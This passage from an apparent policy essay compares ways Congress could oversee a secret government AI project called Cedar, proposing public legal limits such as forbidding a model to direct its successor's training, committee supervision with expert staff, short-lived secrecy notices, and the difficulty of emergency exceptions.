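| Presidential determination | Committees would probably hear about it soon after the president signed, if exposure of the model could damage relations abroad. The plan would go ahead. |
| Approval by ordinary law | Probably none, because training a new model looks like development, which agencies could do without approval. |
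| Project board | Cedar could not start without a supermajority of the board. |
| Joint select committee | Members could investigate with expert staff if they learned of the plan, but could not block it alone. |

The board does best here because Hastings-Woodhouse designed it for decisions made inside a laboratory. Congress could close the gap in O'Keefe's proposal by adding such decisions to the list of protected uses.

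### Public limits, committee supervision and brief secrets

Congress could combine the strongest parts of these proposals. It would pass a public law defining the purpose of a government AI project and what the project must not do. Full committees with expert staff would supervise the secret work, and the eight leaders would hear only about operations that had to stay secret for a short time.

The law could set firm limits without revealing how any model works. Two bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban AI that surpasses people across most fields. The House bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new department wrote safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Many members think such limits go too far, but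 they can argue about them in public. A milder law might let the government build advanced models but forbid any model to direct the training of another until Congress voted to allow it.

The committees would check whether the project was obeying the law. Their staff could come from an office like the one O'Keefe proposes and could receive reports whenever a model passed a set threshold. The intelligence and defense committees together have well over a hundred members, so this would mean telling many more than eight. The members would not need the weights or the details of training methods, which the project could share with a few cleared engineers.

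The eight would keep part of their present role. If the CIA planned to disable a rival's data center next week, the president could tell only them beforehand. The president would have to tell the full committees once the operation ended, or after 30 days at the latest. This fixed deadline would prevent a president from renewing the restriction for years, which section 3093 now allows.

Under this arrangement, the Cedar director would not take his plan to the Gang of Eight, because the project would last more than 30 days. Congress would have debated in public whether a model may train its successor and on what terms. The director would then have to show the committees' staff that the project met those terms. The public would not know everything about Cedar, but its representatives would have voted on the most important choice.

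The arrangement would have trouble keeping up with fast progress, because Congress could not vote on every model if a project trained a new one every few weeks. Congress could instead decide once which kinds of steps were acceptable and give a board binding authority to judge whether each new model qualified. The board would then apply limits set by elected legislators, which partly answers the objection that nobody elected its members.

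The executive branch would also have a reason to describe a long program as a series of short operations. Congress could guard against this by having committee staff, as well as the administration, check whether each restricted notice concerned something temporary. A few staff members would then need to see every notice.

Limits that applied only to government projects would be easy to evade, since an agency could let a company take the most dangerous step and buy the result. The September accord between Trump and the AI companies is voluntary, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* quotes an advocate of mandatory audits who says models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful. The law would therefore have to bind private laboratories too, which would make it harder to pass.

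An emergency exception would be the hardest part to write. A president who believed that China was about to pull ahead would want permission to skip the limits, and Congress might grant it in advance, as FISA does for surveillance in the first 15 days of a declared war. A president can stop that surveillance on the sixteenth day, but nobody can be sure of reversing the effects of a more capable AI successor that quickly. An exception for such a system might therefore defeat the limit in the one case where it was most needed.
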